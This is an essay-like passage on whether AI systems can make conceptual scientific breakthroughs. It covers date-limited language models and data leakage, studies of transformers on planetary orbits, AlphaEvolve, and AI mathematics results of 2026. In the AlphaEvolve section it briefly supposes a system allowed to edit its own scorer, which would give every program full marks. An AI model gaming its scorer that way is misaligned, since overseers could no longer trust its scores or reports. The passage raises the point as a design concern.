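AI researchers can try to recreate a single past discovery by training a language model only on text written before a chosen date and seeing whether it arrives at what scientists found later. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed giving a model everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Hassabis thinks this would be a test of general AI.

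A more detailed procedure, the Einstein Test, also dates from 2026. An expert committee chooses a breakthrough without telling the system's builders which one, and collects the knowledge that existed before it. The system can ask for experiments, and a team gives it the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better than it.

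A cutoff of 1906 would test the disputed part of this history better than Hassabis's cutoff of 1911. Einstein had already published the equivalence principle by then, so a model that had read all the physics of the time would start with the idea that Zahavy calls the jump and would only have to search for the equations.

The Einstein Test can also be too lenient. Lorentz and Poincaré had the same equations as Einstein by 1905, so a system that reproduced their theory, including the ether, could reasonably be said to have passed the test for special relativity.

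### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to derive quantum theory and both theories of relativity. The model has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hla described to it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift.

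The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. But it did not develop the idea, and 张 reports that most of its answers only sounded like old physics. The model may also have been repeating an older idea, since Newton thought that light consisted of particles and many nineteenth-century books discuss his theory. Picking that answer out from the others also took a reader who knew quantum theory.

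Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They hope to find out whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's universal machine of 1936. So far they have mostly tested simpler things. In one test, they checked whether a model that has never read about digital computers can write Python programs after seeing a few examples. It can write some very short ones. Given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The same edit solves the egg problem, and the model made it without testing alternatives one by one.

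Date-limited language models are useful for this purpose only if their training text contains nothing written after the cutoff. The 1930 model, however, can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because scanned books are often misdated and old books may have modern introductions. Training a model to hold a conversation can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a current AI model, Claude, to grade answers during this training, and afterward a smaller version of their model answered in lists, like a web article.

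Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent this in their own model, TypewriterLM. When they trained it to answer questions, they used answers containing only words from the old source documents and a short list of words like "the" and "this". They then asked several date-limited models about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only answers that gave the right year, and the higher figure also counts answers that got the year wrong but showed some knowledge of the event.

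| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0–0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| Levine and colleagues' model | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0–0.9% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because testing a model can only detect leaked information that the model recalls. TypewriterLM gave full answers about 6 per cent of the events it was supposed to know, so it would probably also fail to mention most later events that had leaked into its training text. Luo and colleagues make this point themselves and expect leakage to become a bigger problem as the models get larger.

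They traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that sometimes date every volume of a series by the year the series began. The journal *Annalen der Physik* began in 1799 and published Einstein's main account of general relativity in 1916. A filter that relied on the starting date would let that paper into the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff, and that paper alone would be enough to spoil a test on relativity.

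### What the failures show

Hla's model scored 23.9 per cent on a set of harder school science questions that Luo and colleagues gave it. The questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing would score about the same. A model that cannot do school science was unlikely to discover relativity. Even if large language models could make such discoveries, a small one would still fail perhaps 99 times in 100. If no language model could make them, it would fail every time. By Bayes' rule, the failure barely favours the view that no language model can make such discoveries.

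Size explains only part of the 1930 model's low score. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 51.6 per cent on the same questions, while the 1930 model, which is three times as large, scored 35.6 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the training text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on machine scans of old books learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on copies that people typed out. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raises this to 70 per cent.

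The old text also contains little of the relevant physics. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, and papers from the Royal Society make up about 0.13 per cent. All of the text is in English, but Einstein, Planck and Lorentz published much of their most important work in German. A physicist who had read only this collection would also have struggled to discover general relativity.

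Larger models of this kind are coming. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far weaker than the best systems of 2026, and one with a 1911 cutoff would have even less text to train on. So far, only weak models have been trained without text about relativity. More old text alone will not be enough to produce a strong one, so researchers would need ways to train a strong model on much less text.

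Prompts are a separate difficulty, because whoever tells the model what to work on knows the answer. The lift thought experiment contains most of the equivalence principle, so a model given it would have done little by concluding that gravity resembles acceleration. Even the bare facts of the photoelectric effect are a hint, because they pick out one puzzle from the hundreds that occupied physicists in 1900. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, takes a different approach with models trained on modern text. It rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, so that the model has to work out the solution instead of recalling it. This makes recall harder, but the person who writes the puzzle still defines the problem, which can be most of the work in a scientific revolution.

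### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Researchers can avoid old text by generating the data themselves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict each planet's next position. It did this very well, even for solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's theory or had only become good at continuing curves.

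Their method is to give the trained model a small amount of data on a new task and see how it generalises. If the model represents planets in terms of masses, positions and forces, it should quickly learn to predict the force on a planet. But its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers looked for a formula that would reproduce them, they got nonsensical formulas that differed depending on which part of the data they used. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where models seemed to track which moves were legal next rather than the position on the board.

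This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require the right theory, but the experiment did little to favor Newton's. For simplicity, Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse and Kepler's laws were enough to predict its motion. Newton's theory is better than Kepler's because it also explains tides, falling stones, and why real planets stray from their ellipses, but the data included none of these.

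*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found part of the cause of the failure in how the first model received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide in the simulated solar systems, and had given every interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two. The model learned only roughly which intervals were close together, so it could not work out the distance to the sun, on which the gravitational force depends.

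Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers and added some noise to the training data, so that small errors would not build up from one prediction to the next. The new model learned to fit ellipses, much as Kepler did. They then limited how far back it could look. The reason this matters is clear from Newton's law written for short time steps of length $\Delta t$:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\mathbf{r}_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

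Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, measured from the sun, and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it without using the last term, but a model given only the last few positions has to compute how the planet's path is bending at that moment. When Liu and colleagues shortened the stretch the model was given, they found that it represented the force internally.

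A transformer can find Newtonian forces, and the assumptions it needed were quite general. Liu and colleagues did not build in the fact that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. But they chose the short window because they knew that predicting motion with Newton's laws requires only the recent past, and they knew which quantity to look for inside the network. They also made the step from Kepler to Newton themselves by changing the model's design, and no model that had learned ellipses went on to discover forces by itself.

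Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the original study, thinks researchers should judge such systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by accuracy. These are three of Kuhn's five values, and researchers who used them would also face the difficulty of deciding how much weight to give each.

### Programs that evolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is much closer to a working version of Campbell's variation and selection. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a second program that runs and scores each candidate. A language model then receives some of the better programs found so far, with their scores, and suggests edits. The system scores the edited programs, stores the promising ones, and includes them in later prompts to the model.

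AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice to 4×4 matrices takes $7 \times 7 = 49$.

This kind of system avoids some of the problems that affect simpler incremental models. Python can express any computation, so the hypothesis space does not limit the search. The language model generates sensible edits, some of them large, and the system stores varied programs, so the search can continue from one that is not currently the best.

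AlphaEvolve's task and scorer stay the same throughout. In the matrix problem, the scorer checks that the answer is right and counts multiplications. On a real computer, moving numbers in and out of memory often takes longer than multiplying them. A person might reasonably decide that counting multiplications is the wrong way to measure speed, and would then write a new scorer, but AlphaEvolve could not reach that conclusion from its scores.

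Letting the system edit its own scorer would not solve the problem, because the easiest way to raise scores would be to give every program full marks. The system would need a separate standard for judging changes to the scorer. Laudan argued that scientists have such standards, since they can use their theories and aims to criticise their methods. A designer could build in several standards and use each to check the others, but would still have to decide which may change and when.

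### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems have solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. The new algorithms need only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows.

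In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann had suggested in 1859 that certain zeros of the function

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s},$$

once one extends it to all complex numbers except 1, lie on a single line, where the real part of $s$ is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, and Claude did more of it towards the end. Both this proof and OpenAI's refutation came in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

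On 2 December a five-page paper by Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator maps some smaller, nonzero subspace into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on the infinite-dimensional spaces that physicists use in quantum theory also does this for some closed subspace. Claude constructed a bounded operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

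All three problems look like puzzles in Kuhn's sense. People had posed them in terms every specialist understood and had agreed in advance on what would count as a solution. The same is true of two other results from 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Later Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one system of polynomial equations can be reversed by another. Apart from the Riemann proof, each result consists of finding an object, such as an algorithm, an operator or an arrangement of points, whose properties the question already specified, and a fixed test works well for that kind of task.

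The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closest to a change of foundations, because many researchers had built on the hypothesis. They had shown that fast solutions to certain problems would make the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, false, and they took this as evidence that the problems were hard. For example, a computer can find the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another in time that grows with the square of the length. In 2015 researchers showed that a much faster method would contradict the stronger version. Their proof is still correct, but because the stronger version is also false, the proof no longer gives a reason to think a faster method is impossible.

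Researchers in the field have given up a belief they took for granted, and such beliefs are part of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. But they accepted that the belief was false by the standards they already had, and within days some of them posted simpler proofs that it was false. Nobody needed to learn a new meaning of "algorithm" or a new idea of proof. This change is like Laudan's cases in which theories change but methods do not, and unlike the dispute between Priestley and Lavoisier.

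Answering an old question in an old language is not necessarily normal science. For centuries mathematicians looked for a general formula to solve equations of the fifth degree. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula of the usual kind exists. Around 1830 Évariste Galois explained which equations have one, using what we now call groups, which went on to change what algebra is about.

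The use of Lean does not settle the matter either. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that Lean can show that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms but is not designed to show that the axioms need replacing. This is a serious limitation in physics, where new axioms often lead to different predictions. But most new concepts in mathematics are definitions built on the usual axioms, and a group can be defined in Lean in a few lines. A proof in Lean could therefore contain an idea as important as Galois's. The proof's length does not show whether it contains one. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines and a later one had 76,000, but removing repetition can shorten a proof as much as finding a better concept can.

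So far, the clearest opinions about new concepts concern the earlier results. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, notes that the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture used advanced tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Mullainathan calls the result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply trying everything. He adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. De Benedetto and Poth would probably count such a combination as conceptual change.

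The Jacobian counterexample was hard to understand at first, but people later worked backwards from it to a geometric explanation that also covers other cases. If this becomes common, AI may supply surprising facts and people may turn them into concepts. Galois's ideas reached print only in 1846, fourteen years after his death, and mathematicians took decades more to see how widely they applied. It may also take a while to see how widely the proofs of late 2026 apply, though perhaps not as long.

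### Whether present methods can find new principles

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories.

| Type of discovery | By people | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | Transistors | Predicting weather and the shapes of proteins |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | None |

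They think new ideas are easy to produce, and they cite the Erdős and Jacobian results as evidence that AI has no fundamental limit on creativity. They attribute the gap instead to the difficulty of judging which idea deserves years of work before there is much evidence for it. Experienced physicists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so language models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards answers that sound reasonable to most experts, whereas a revolutionary idea usually sounds wrong to those experts at first.

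They also think the field is moving away from theory. Early programs searched for equations, but many of the most successful recent systems predict without stating any. Shalyt and colleagues point out that such a system cannot have a crisis in Kuhn's sense. When it predicts badly, someone retrains it, and there is no explicit assumption to give up.

This is a fair description of the record in physics, but an empty cell in the table is weak evidence about what AI can do. If people have made twenty discoveries of the third type since Newton's *Principia* of 1687, they have averaged about one every 17 years. AI systems have been able to do independent research for only a year or two, but they work much faster than people and in far greater numbers, so the evidence will be stronger if the cell is still empty in a few years.

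Some people expect present methods to fill this gap. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argued that a small number of researchers make many of the major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters and that more of it would bring more discoveries. The mathematics of 2026 gives this view some support, because connecting number theory to a question about points in a plane takes judgement about what might work, which nobody programmed in.

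Like Zahavy, Shalyt and colleagues think language models lack something they would need, but they think training could supply most of it. They suggest rewarding systems for good questions as well as good answers, and training them to keep working on an unpopular idea for a long time. They also propose a kind of Lean in reverse, in which an AI system puts forward temporary axioms, works out their consequences, and changes the axioms when they lead to a contradiction or a false prediction. This would still be an incremental model, but it could edit its principles. Its weakness would be that a good principle may not produce results for years, as Einstein's work on gravity showed.

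They differ on whether a system can learn that kind of patience from problems with clear answers. Proofs are ideal for training because a computer can check each one immediately. There is no such check for whether a question is worth asking. People chose all the questions behind the 2026 results, so those results do not show that skill at proofs carries over to choosing questions.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest an experiment that would avoid the problem with old text. Researchers could invent a world with hidden laws, let an AI system experiment in it, and see whether it comes up with a simple theory. No book contains the answer, so the strongest models could take part. The designers would have to make sure that the system's starting concepts are wrong for that world, not merely incomplete. Otherwise it could succeed by filling in details, as Liu and colleagues' model did once they had given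 it the right window.
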